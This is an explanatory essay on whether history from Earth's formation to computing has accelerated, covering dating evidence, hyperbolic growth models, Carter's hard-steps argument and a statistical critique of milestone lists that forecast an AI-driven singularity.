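# Accelerating history from Earth's formation to computing, and what it implies about an AI takeoff

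## The timeline from Earth's formation to computing, and how acceleration is measured

Accelerating history is the idea that major changes in life on Earth, and later in human society and technology, have come at shorter and shorter intervals. For most of Earth's history, microbes were its only life. Farming began about 11,000 years ago, efficient steam power about 250 years ago, and electronic computing roughly a lifetime ago. Since the mid-twentieth century, various scientists, economists and futurists have tried to use this pattern to forecast the future. Some, including Theodore Modis, Alexander Panov and Ray Kurzweil, listed milestones and examined the trend in the gaps between them. Others fitted equations to world population or world output. The economist Robin Hanson divided the past into long periods of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own typical growth rate. Many of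 these forecasts predict another major transition, usually with artificial intelligence (AI) as the proposed cause.

All of them need dates and some measure of what is speeding up, and the dates are better established than the measures.

### How firm the dates are

Plate tectonics has destroyed Earth's first rocks, so geologists work out the planet's age indirectly, from meteorites and from the way decaying uranium changes the mix of lead isotopes in old ores. The United States Geological Survey's *Age of the Earth* gives an age of 4.54 billion years, accurate to within 1 per cent, or about 45 million years.

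Genetic evidence puts the start of life earlier than rocks do. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, finds only tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old, where non-biological chemistry could have left similar traces, and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago. Molecular clocks use the number of genetic differences between two lineages to estimate how long ago they split, with fossils to set the rate at which differences accumulate. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* uses this method to date the last common ancestor of everything now alive to about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.33 to 4.09). Almost no rock survives from that time to check the estimate against.

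The date for the rise of oxygen depends on which threshold is used. In oxygen-free air, sunlight produces an unusual pattern of sulphur isotopes, and that pattern disappears from sediments during the Great Oxidation Event. Heard, Ostrander and colleagues (2025), in *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event*, place the event between about 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago, and oxygen levels may have risen and fallen several times in that period. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* gives a range of 2.4 to 2.1 billion years ago and describes the event as one of three steps, with near-modern levels reached after 419 million years ago.

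Complex cells, or eukaryotes, keep their genes in a nucleus and draw energy from mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Kay, Spang and colleagues applied a molecular clock to duplicated genes in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (2025). They found that complex features began to accumulate about 3 billion years ago, that mitochondria arrived around 2.2 billion years ago, and that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. A critical reply, *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that these findings rest too heavily on a single type of analysis, and dates that ancestor to nearer 2 billion years ago.

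The dating of the first animals shows how such disagreements arise. The oldest certain animal fossils are 574 million years old, but molecules characteristic of sponges have been found in rocks more than 635 million years old. A molecular clock might settle the matter, but it needs a maximum age, a date by which animals had not yet evolved, and that can only come from a well-preserved deposit with no animals in it. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, tried several such deposits. The clock gave about 590 million years ago with China's Weng'an deposit as the maximum, and 746 to 791 million with three older deposits. They distrust Weng'an because a Mongolian deposit with similar microfossils, from a time when animals certainly existed, also contains no definite animals.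 Their own estimate is roughly 800 to 700 million years ago, while *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* gives 613 to 593 million.

Stone tools have a similar problem at a smaller scale. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes sharp-edged tools from Kenya that are 2.75 million years old. The oldest Oldowan sites date from 2.9 to 2.6 million years ago, and cruder tools go back more than 3 million years. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) cites tools from 3.3 million years ago but starts slightly earlier, with cut marks on Ethiopian bones. A statistical extrapolation in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* reaches back 3.89 million years. *Homo sapiens* was in Africa over 300,000 years ago, according to *Early hominins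 from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026), which also describes Moroccan fossils from near the base of the lineage, dated to about 773,000 years ago.

Most of the later dates below come from Doncaster's *Timeline of the Human Condition*, a list of hundreds of events on the University of Southampton's website. For these, deciding what counts as the event is harder than dating it. People in the Fertile Crescent were cultivating wild barley and oats by 9500 BCE, but domesticated wheat dates from about 8000 BCE. James Watt's steam engine of 1769 was the first cost-effective one, but Thomas Newcomen's engines had pumped water out of mines since 1712. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, have no agreed starting date. The table uses Google's PaLM, an example in Our World in Data's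 *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), to represent them.

The fourth column compresses Earth's 4.54 billion years into one calendar year, with the present at midnight on 31 December. A day is then 12.4 million years and a second is 144 years.

| Transition | Date | Uncertainty | On the one-year scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.54 billion years ago | under 1% | 1 January | USGS |
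| Last common ancestor of all life | about 4.2 billion | 4.33–4.09 billion; from genes only | 28 January | *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* |
| Abundant traces of life | 3.5 billion | tenuous signs at 3.8–3.7 billion | 25 March | Westall |
| Oxygen in the air | 2.43–2.22 billion | may have risen and fallen | 19 June to 6 July | Heard and colleagues |
| Complex cells (last common ancestor) | 1.80–1.67 billion | disputed; perhaps 2 billion | 9 to 19 August | Kay and colleagues |
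| Animals | about 800–700 million | rival estimate 613–593 million; fossils from 574 million | 28 October to 5 November | Lole Durbin and colleagues |
| Plants on land | about 500 million | green algae; plants with veins by 432 million | 21 November | Doncaster |
| Mammals | about 178 million | warm-blooded forerunners at 210 million | 17 December | Doncaster |
| Stone tools | about 3.3 million | 2.9 to 3.9 million, by definition and method | 31 December, 5.38 pm | Our World in Data |
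| Control of fire | about 1 million | possibly 1.5 million | 10.04 pm | Our World in Data |
| *Homo sapiens* | over 300,000 | gradual emergence | 11.25 pm | Hublin and colleagues |
| Farming | 9500–8000 BCE | cultivation came before domestication | 80 to 70 seconds to midnight | Doncaster |
| Writing | about 3200 BCE | number signs a century earlier | 36 seconds | Doncaster |
| Printing press (Gutenberg) | about 1440 | movable type is older in China | 4 seconds | Doncaster |
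| Steam engine (Watt) | 1769 | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 1.8 seconds | Doncaster |
| Electronic computer (Colossus) | 1944 | Zuse's programmable Z3, 1941 | 0.6 seconds | Doncaster |
| Microprocessor | about 1970 | a year or so | 0.4 seconds | Doncaster |
| Large language models (PaLM) | 2022 | smaller ones some years earlier | 0.03 seconds | Our World in Data |

If Earth's history is compressed into one calendar year, the first animals appear in late autumn and the first stone tools early in the evening of December 31. Farming begins about 70 seconds before midnight, if dated by domesticated wheat. Electronic computers arrive about half a second before midnight, which is about the length of a human life on this scale.

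### Three things that might be accelerating

The last rows of the table look like acceleration. But writers on the subject use that word to mean at least three different things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

One measure of acceleration is the gap between chosen events. In Our World in Data's chronology, 2.4 million years separate the first stone tools from controlled fire, several thousand years separate farming, writing and the wheel from one another, and after 1800 inventions follow in quick succession. The gaps depend on which events are chosen, so they would change if a row were removed from the table above or added from the hundreds that Doncaster lists. Even in the table as it stands, the gaps do not shrink steadily. About 600 million years separate the rise of oxygen from the last common ancestor of complex cells, and then roughly a billion years pass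 before animals appear.

Another measure is the growth rate of a quantity, usually population or gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Doncaster has world population passing 5 million in 8100 BCE, 50 million in 2800 BCE and 500 million in 1542. It passed 5 billion in 1987. These three tenfold increases took 5,300 years, about 4,300 years and 445 years. This measure doesn't require deciding which inventions mattered, though the early figures are rough estimates.

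People also point to the improvement of a single technology, most often computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A similar trend exists in AI training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. According to Our World in Data, this doubled roughly every 20 months for six decades, then about every six months from about 2010 to the time of writing in 2022.

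These measures can move in opposite directions. World population growth peaked at 2.07 per cent a year in 1968 and has since slowed, while the growth of training computation sped up. Better chips are not, on their own, evidence that the world economy is growing faster. A steady doubling every 20 months is also not an acceleration in the sense that matters for most of the forecasts, because its percentage growth rate is constant.

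### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. In exponential growth it stays fixed. If Y is the quantity and g its growth rate, then

dY/dt = gY, which gives Y(t) = Y₀ · e^(gt), with doubling time ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g.

An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years, however large it gets. The yearly increase grows only because 3 per cent of a larger economy is a larger amount.

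In super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is the special case in which the rate rises with the size of the thing that is growing:

dY/dt = a · Y^(1+b), with a and b greater than zero.

The growth rate is now a · Y^b, so every increase in Y makes the next increase come sooner. The solution is

Y(t) = [ab(S − t)]^(−1/b),

where S is a fixed date. As t approaches S the bracket shrinks to zero and Y goes to infinity. The time left until S is 1 divided by (b × the current growth rate), which makes it easy to check other people's arithmetic.

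AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, for example, examines GWP estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong. In those data, a doubling of the world economy multiplied its absolute yearly increase by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4, whereas exponential growth would have multiplied it by 2. That puts b between 0.5 and 0.75. AI Impacts concludes that an economy on this path would reach infinity about 200 years after its growth rate reached 1 per cent a year. This is right for b = 0.5, since 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200, but with b = 0.75 it would take about 133 years.

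It may seem odd that a quantity could double without end before a fixed date. Suppose that the doubling time starts at 100 years and halves with each doubling. The doublings then take

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 years,

and infinitely many of them fit into two centuries. The size after t years is 200 / (200 − t) times the starting size, which is the hyperbolic formula with b = 1. After ten doublings the quantity is 1,024 times as large and 71 days remain. After twenty it is more than a million times as large, with about 100 minutes to go.

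For the quantity to become infinite by a finite date, its doubling times must shrink fast enough. If the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, growth still accelerates for ever. But the total time, 100 + 50 + 33.3 + 25 + …, has no upper limit, so the quantity is finite on every date.

| Doublings so far | Size | Years taken: always 100 per doubling | Years taken: 100, 50, 33.3, 25 … | Years taken: 100, 50, 25, 12.5 … |
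|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4× | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 8× | 300 | 183 | 175 |
| 5 | 32× | 500 | 228 | 194 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 1,000 | 293 | 199.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576× | 2,000 | 360 | 199.9998 |
| Without end | infinite | never | never | 200 |

After three doublings, the two accelerating columns are only eight years apart. Historical population figures may be wrong by a large margin, so it would be hard to tell from them which column the world was following, even though only one of the two has an end date.

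### How to read the graphs

On a graph with evenly spaced axes, exponential and hyperbolic growth look much the same: a long flat stretch, then a steep rise. With exponential growth, the steep rise appears near the end of the graph wherever the graph stops, so its position doesn't show when growth took off. In his article for Our World in Data, Max Roser tried a straight timeline of technology but found it "almost empty", with the developments crowded into the right-hand corner, so he drew a spiral instead.

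A semi-log graph has an ordinary horizontal axis for time and a logarithmic vertical axis for size, so equal vertical distances represent equal multiples. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. Super-exponential growth curves upwards, and a hyperbola becomes vertical at S. On Our World in Data's chart of training computation, each grid line is 100 times the one below. The trend is nearly straight on either side of a bend around 2010, where it switches from one exponential to a faster one. Before the bend, computation doubles every 20 months and takes about 11 years to rise from one grid line to the next. After it, computation doubles every six months and takes a little over three years. Neither exponential reaches infinity at any date.

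A log-log graph uses logarithmic scales on both axes. If the horizontal axis is the time left until S, a hyperbola becomes a straight line with slope −1/b, while an exponential appears as a curve. Whoever draws the graph must choose S beforehand. Timelines in "years before present" implicitly set the end point at today. *Burn Selection*, a paper on fire in human evolution, has such a timeline covering the last 2 million years, and its caption links the logarithmic scale to the accelerating pace of innovation. This scale gives the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago as much room as the period from a million to 100,000 years ago. It would stretch the years next to any end point in the same way, so only the spacing of events along the axis, not the scale itself, could be evidence of acceleration.

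AI Impacts avoids the problem by leaving dates off the axes. Its graph plots the doubling time of GWP against the logarithm of GWP, with dates marked along the curve. Exponential growth would be a horizontal line. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls as GWP rises, and if the doubling time is also on a logarithmic scale, the line is straight with slope −b.

### Singularity and takeoff

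The date S is a mathematical singularity, the moment at which a fitted formula reaches infinity. No population or economy can be infinite, so the formula must stop describing the world at some point before S. The date also depends on which period's data the formula is fitted to. When AI Impacts extrapolated from growth between about 0 and 500 CE, the singularity fell between 1700 and 2000. Growth from 500 to 1000 CE put it around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 put it late in the twentieth century. Growth actually dropped well below the trend in the twentieth century.

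A technological singularity is a predicted period of change so fast, usually because of AI, that life is transformed beyond forecasting. It does not require hyperbolic growth. A world economy that doubled every year would be growing exponentially, with no end date in its formula, and would soon be unrecognisable. In Our World in Data, Roser suggests that if AI comes to drive innovation, change that now takes decades might happen within a year. This does not require hyperbolic growth either, so evidence against a particular value of S is not evidence against his idea. A good hyperbolic fit to the past also does little to support his idea unless the mechanism behind the fit still operates.

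Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. Writers call it fast or slow based on how long it lasts, regardless of when it begins, so someone can expect human-level AI late in the century and still expect a takeoff of a few months. The geological calendar is too coarse to show the difference between fast and slow takeoffs, because one year and thirty years differ on it by only a fifth of a second, even though that difference is most of a person's working life.

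## Whether biological evolution sped up

Most of the apparent acceleration in the geological calendar comes after the first animals, when events are closer together. The gaps between earlier events are long and irregular, and they don't get steadily shorter, whether the origin of life is dated from rocks or from genes.

After the first animals, the table's entries are closer together but also narrower in scope. Mammals are one class of animals, whereas complex cells gave rise to every animal, plant and fungus. If the table gave each major group of bacteria its own row, as it does for mammals, it would have many more entries from the first three billion years.

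Rates of change among animals don't show steady acceleration either. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* estimates how fast animals' physical features changed, using three rival timescales for their early history. On all three, the rate reached a low in the middle of the Ediacaran period, peaked near the start of the Cambrian, about 539 million years ago, then dropped steeply and was still falling in the Ordovician, the period after the Cambrian. Other measures may behave differently, including animal brain size, which Hanson's model of growth modes uses.

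### Major evolutionary transitions

Biologists have tried to choose events by a rule instead of by their apparent importance. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the eight major evolutionary transitions that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 1995. In three of them, replicating molecules came together in compartments, separate genes joined into chromosomes, and DNA and proteins took over from RNA. The other five are the origins of complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular organisms, colonies such as those of ants, and human societies.

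Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had two kinds of change in mind. In one, formerly independent things join into a larger unit and can then reproduce only as parts of it, as happened to the bacteria that became mitochondria. In the other, living things acquire a new way to store and pass on information, as humans did with language. Such changes affect what can evolve afterwards. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which let organisms build networks of genes that separate replicating molecules could not.

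An event can therefore be important without being a major transition. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, for example, changed the whole planet but doesn't qualify. A major transition also needn't have anything to do with human origins, as the colonies of naked mole-rats show. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) call it a category error to use the transitions as a list of steps towards humans. Biologists also disagree about which events count. According to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, one leading approach includes only the formation of new units from independent ones, which excludes sex and language.

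The transitions don't speed up towards the present. Half of the original eight belong to early evolution. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) points out that several came before the first bacteria, so those happened very early in Earth's history.

### Carter's hard steps

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter noted that evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation, while the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion. These numbers differ only by a factor of about two, though nothing obvious connects them. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves beside a younger Sun. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be a coincidence between unrelated processes. Carter preferred a third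 possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved anyway.

His argument depends on observer selection, which means that some evidence reaches us only because we exist to collect it. Carter compared this to setting a mousetrap in a barn that is losing wheat. Catching a mouse doesn't show that mice rather than rats are eating the wheat, because the trap can't catch rats. In the same way, people can only look back on a history in which every step needed to produce them succeeded, so their existence is not evidence that those steps were likely.

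A hard step, in Carter's sense, is one whose average waiting time is longer than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) illustrates this with dice. Getting two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average, so it is a hard step if only a dozen throws are available but easy with several hundred.

Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order within a window of length T, and that step i has a constant rate λᵢ once the step before it is complete. The probability density for a particular set of dates t₁, t₂, … tₙ is

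λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) · λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂−t₁)) · … · λₙe^(−λₙ(tₙ−tₙ₋₁)).

Because the steps are hard, each λT is small and the exponentials are all close to 1. That leaves λ₁λ₂…λₙ, which is the same for every set of dates. So if all the steps did succeed, their dates behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T and then numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, which gives

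expected date of step k = kT / (n + 1).

The expected gap does not depend on a step's rate, so a step with an average wait of a trillion years has the same expected gap as one with an average wait of 100 billion. The chance of finishing all n steps by time t rises in proportion to tⁿ. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, treating a tumour as the result of several rare mutations, and *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) reports that the power law holds for cancer.

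With five steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, the expected gap is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92 billion years. The table below starts the window at Earth's formation and uses the five candidates that Mills and colleagues found most popular in earlier work.

| Step | Expected date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.6 billion years ago | abundant traces at 3.5 billion; genes suggest 4.2 billion |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 billion | brief signs of oxygen by 2.9 billion; lasting rise at 2.43–2.22 billion |
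| Complex cells | 1.8 billion | last common ancestor at 1.80–1.67 billion |
| Animals | 0.9 billion | about 0.8–0.7 billion |
| *Homo sapiens* | about now | over 300,000 years ago |
| Window closes | 1 billion years from now | 0.5 to 1.5 billion years from now |

The actual dates match the expected ones well, and the model assumes no acceleration. Even if the model is right, the match could easily have been much worse, since the standard deviation of each expected date is between 0.8 and 1.0 billion years. The last two rows are not independent evidence for the model, because Carter chose the number of steps to fit them. The expected time left after the final step is T / (n + 1). In 1983, the Sun's lifetime seemed to set the limit, which left about half the window remaining, so Carter estimated one or two steps. Later climate research suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too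 hot in roughly a billion years, so he raised the number to five or six.

His candidates in 1983 were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language.

### How long the steps usually take

If the expected gaps don't depend on the rates, we can learn only a limited amount about those rates from the fossil record. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to work out how much. They used Bayesian statistics, which start with a spread of possible values and reweight them by how well each accounts for the data. Their fullest model has four transitions: life, complex cells, sex, and intelligence with language. They gave equal starting weight to every order of magnitude for the average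 wait before each transition, from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then corrected for observer selection by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would happen while Earth was habitable.

Very short average waits fitted the fossil record badly, because a transition that took a billion years almost certainly does not have an average wait of 100 million years. But the calculation found no upper limit, and even an average of a million billion years was compatible with the record. In the four-step version, more than 99 per cent of the final weight fell on rates that would give a planet like Earth less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence in time.

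The result depended heavily on the starting assumptions, which put 82 per cent of the weight on such rates before any dates were included. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the dates can't distinguish long waits from extremely long ones, so the extreme figures depend on the upper limit they chose for the average wait. They argue that a limit low enough to reverse the result would be unreasonable. In the three-step version, for example, the limit would have to be about 40 billion years or less for even a tenth of the final weight to fall on rates with a better than 10 per cent chance of success.

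Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result also depends on the disputed assumption that our existence is no evidence about how common observers are. Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, a theory gains weight in proportion to the number of observers it implies, so the same data favour fast steps that reliably lead to intelligence. They don't adopt this principle because it would also favour almost any theory, however strange, that contained enough observers.

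### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. A step is thought improbable mainly because it seems to have happened only once, but other instances may have left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of algae and plants did something similar. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If that small group had died out more than a billion years ago, its fossils would probably not reveal a second origin.

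An early success can also prevent later ones. Oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began, so life may have started only once even if its origin was easy.

Mills and colleagues explain the dates by changes in the environment. They estimate that complex cells needed between 0.001 and 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the air has had that much since the Great Oxidation Event. Animals needed perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent, though this figure is disputed. People need 53 to 59 per cent to live somewhere permanently, judging by the highest-altitude settlements, and fires in the open need about 88 per cent. Oxygen didn't reliably reach those levels until 420 to 400 million years ago. On these figures, Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9 per cent of its history, whereas Carter treated it as suitable throughout.

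Low oxygen is a good explanation for why humans could not have appeared two billion years ago, but a weaker one for why they took another 400 million years once the air was suitable. Watson sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. By some estimates, there was also enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils. The rise of oxygen also needs explaining. Carter suggested that it was a by-product of hard steps, with sexual reproduction leading to more varied life, which buried more carbon and left more oxygen in the air. Mills and colleagues think oxygen was likely to rise once photosynthesis existed, but accept that if it wasn't, a version of the hard-steps model would still be viable.

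Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested an oxygen delay in their model by making two late transitions impossible until oxygen was high enough. This strengthened the case for fast rates, but over 60 per cent of the weight stayed on rates that gave intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving.

Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any one of the steps might have waited for the right conditions. But he objects that Mills and colleagues don't explain why the gaps between steps are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left, which would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He also thinks they need another explanation for the lack of visible alien civilisations.

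The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. If five steps fell at random in 5.5 billion years, the shortest of the four gaps between them would average about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.9 billion. Mills and colleagues put the shortest gap at 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 billion, so the steps are more evenly spaced than is typical under the model. This may be partly because Hanson and Watson both used roughly even spacing as a criterion when choosing candidate hard steps.

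Watson combines the two explanations. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods after them in which the next step cannot yet happen, because the planet is still changing. If these delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last step becomes

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1).

If the window is 5.7 billion years long and humans arrived four-fifths of the way through, the original formula gives four steps. A total delay of 1.5 billion years reduces that to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates for the steps before humans are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall consider another source of delay, catastrophes that undo a transition so that it has to evolve again.

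### How to test the two accounts

Astronomers could test this by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects astronomers to find almost no planets with such atmospheres, even if bacteria are widespread. Oxygen alone would not be conclusive, because some non-living processes produce it, but oxygen with methane would be strong evidence of abundant photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues also want biologists to check whether each step was unique, and to work out what conditions it needed and when Earth first provided them.

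Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer different tests of their argument. Evidence of an easy route to life or complex cells would count against it, as would a second independent origin of either. They also predict that planets around red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, are bad places for complex life. If those planets were as habitable as Earth, hard steps would have much more time to happen there and so be far more likely, and we should expect to find ourselves on one of them.

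### What this means for forecasts about technology

Some milestone lists put evolution and human history on a single curve, but neither account of the early record gives a reason to do so. If evolution had to pass hard steps, the early gaps reflect the length of Earth's habitable period and the number of steps, not how fast evolution was working. Continuing the pattern would put the next step about 0.9 billion years away. But Hanson thinks that if humanity expands visibly into space, it will probably do so in far less than a million years, and he infers that no hard step of the old kind lies ahead. If Mills and colleagues are right, the early gaps mostly reflect changes in the air, oceans and rocks, which have little to do with how long it takes to invent a machine.

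The major transitions are more relevant to technology because they show that a new way of passing on information can change what is possible afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether language, writing or computing changed the pace of events, but the transitions don't give us a growth rate for any of them. An unbroken run of successful transitions also doesn't make the next one likely, because any observers would find such a run in their past, however rare it was.

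## Milestone lists that converge on the present

Some of the best-known attempts to put evolution and technology on a single curve use milestone lists, dated lists of the events their authors judged most important. Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting business, published one in 2002. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, presented another in 2003 without knowing about Modis's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's list in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where charts show the gaps between milestones shrinking towards the present.

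### How Modis and Panov made their lists

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis explains that he pooled 302 events from about a dozen timelines, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list from the Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He grouped events that were close together on a logarithmic time scale and used the average date of each group as one of 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil left out the first, the Big Bang, leaving 27. Modis acknowledges that some of the data are weak. One timeline consisted of his own guesses, and another was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

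Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. The table compares some entries in both lists, using dates from Korotayev (2018), *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The last column has more recent estimates.

| Event | Modis | Panov | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion | about 4.2 billion, from genes |
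| Oxygen in the air, complex cells | 2 billion | 1.5 billion | oxygen 2.43–2.22 billion; complex cells 1.80–1.67 billion |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 590–510 million | about 539 million |
| End of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million | 66 million | 66 million |
| Stone tools | 2.2 million | 2.0–1.6 million | about 3.3 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | no separate entry | over 300,000 |
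| Fire | 325,000 | 700,000–600,000 | about 1 million |
| Farming | 11,000 | 12,000–9,000 | 11,500–10,000 |
| Printing in Europe, Renaissance | 1461 | 1450–1550 | about 1440 for Gutenberg's press |
| Steam-powered industry | 1775 | 1830–1840 | 1769 for Watt's engine |
| Mid-twentieth century | 1950: DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950: information revolution | |
| 1990s | 1995: internet, human genome | 1991: end of the Communist bloc | |

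Some of these dates were wrong from the start. Modis's date for the end of the dinosaurs is 11 million years too recent because he averaged it with other events in the same group. His original list also has *Homo sapiens* appearing before people controlled fire. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

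Such errors hardly affect the charts. The ages range from five years to 10 billion years, so moving stone tools back by half their age is a small shift on a logarithmic scale. The overall pattern is therefore robust to bad data, but for the same reason a good fit is not evidence that the dates are right.

### A hyperbola that ends in the 2020s

Kurzweil's log-log charts show each milestone as a dot, with its age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next milestone on the vertical axis. Farming, for example, is at 11,000 years, and the next milestone (the wheel and writing) came about 6,100 years later. The industrial revolution is at 225 years, with 125 years to the next milestone. The dots fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil called one version of the chart "Countdown to Singularity".

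Korotayev turned the gaps into rates by dividing one by each gap, so a gap of 100 years is a rate of 0.01 milestones a year. He then looked for the end date that gave the best fit to each list:

Modis: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989

Panov: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

R² is the share of variation a formula accounts for, so these fits are almost perfect. Both exponents are close enough to 1 to be treated as 1. The formula for Modis's list gives about one milestone per thousand years around 29 CE and about one per century around 1829.

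This is hyperbolic growth in the rate of milestones. Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential, which would give it no end date, but when Korotayev fitted an exponential curve to the same data, it fit badly.

The R² makes the end date look much more certain than it is. Moving the date by 30 years changes the time between it and the start of farming by less than 0.3 per cent, and the time between it and earlier milestones by even less. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few entries, even if the list covers billions of years.

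Other fitting methods give different dates. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists and got 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. Their date for Modis's list is 20 years too late because they counted his ages back from 2020, while he had counted from 2000. This error also puts the internet in 2015. With the ages counted from 2000, their method gives about 2038. Panov's own calculation for his list gave 2004.

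### Why the line is straight

Suppose that someone's milestones are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before some end date. The gaps between them are 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, so each gap is half the distance from the earlier milestone to the end date. More generally, let a be a milestone's distance from the end date, and suppose that the next milestone's distance is a/r. Then

gap = a − a/r = a(1 − 1/r),

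rate = 1/gap = [r / (r − 1)] / a.

This is Korotayev's formula with an exponent of exactly 1. Since log(gap) = log(a) + a constant, a log-log chart of gaps against ages is a straight line with slope 1, whatever the value of r. The line leads towards the date the ages are counted from, which is usually close to when the list was compiled.

Modis's list goes from 10 billion years ago to five years ago in 26 steps, so ages shrink by a factor r of about 2.3 per step. If we count from 2029 instead of 2000, r is 2.1 and r / (r − 1) is about 1.9, close to the 2.05 that Korotayev found. In Panov's list r is about 2.7, which gives 1.6, compared with Korotayev's 1.89. The two lists have similar constants partly because r / (r − 1) falls only from 2 to 1.5 as r goes from 2 to 3.

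The steps don't need to be regular for the fit to look good. Imagine choosing 27 dates at random, with each equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between 34 years and 10 billion years before 2029. The gaps would be erratic, typically missing the line by a factor of almost three. But the ages cover such a huge range that this would hardly matter. In natural logarithms, the variance of the ages would be about 32 and the variance of the errors about 1.1, so

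R² ≈ 32 / (32 + 1.1) ≈ 0.97.

The real lists are more regular than random dates. Every gap in Modis's list is between 34 and 75 per cent of the distance from the earlier milestone to 2029. However, people who compile such lists tend not to choose two milestones that are close together, and Modis's method makes the spacing even more regular. If we scattered 302 dates at random over logarithmic time, sorted them into 28 intervals of equal logarithmic width and averaged the dates in each, the averages would be so evenly spaced that R² would be above 0.999. Modis didn't do exactly this, because he let the visible clusters guide his choice of intervals, but the example shows that an R² of 0.999 is not evidence of a law of history.

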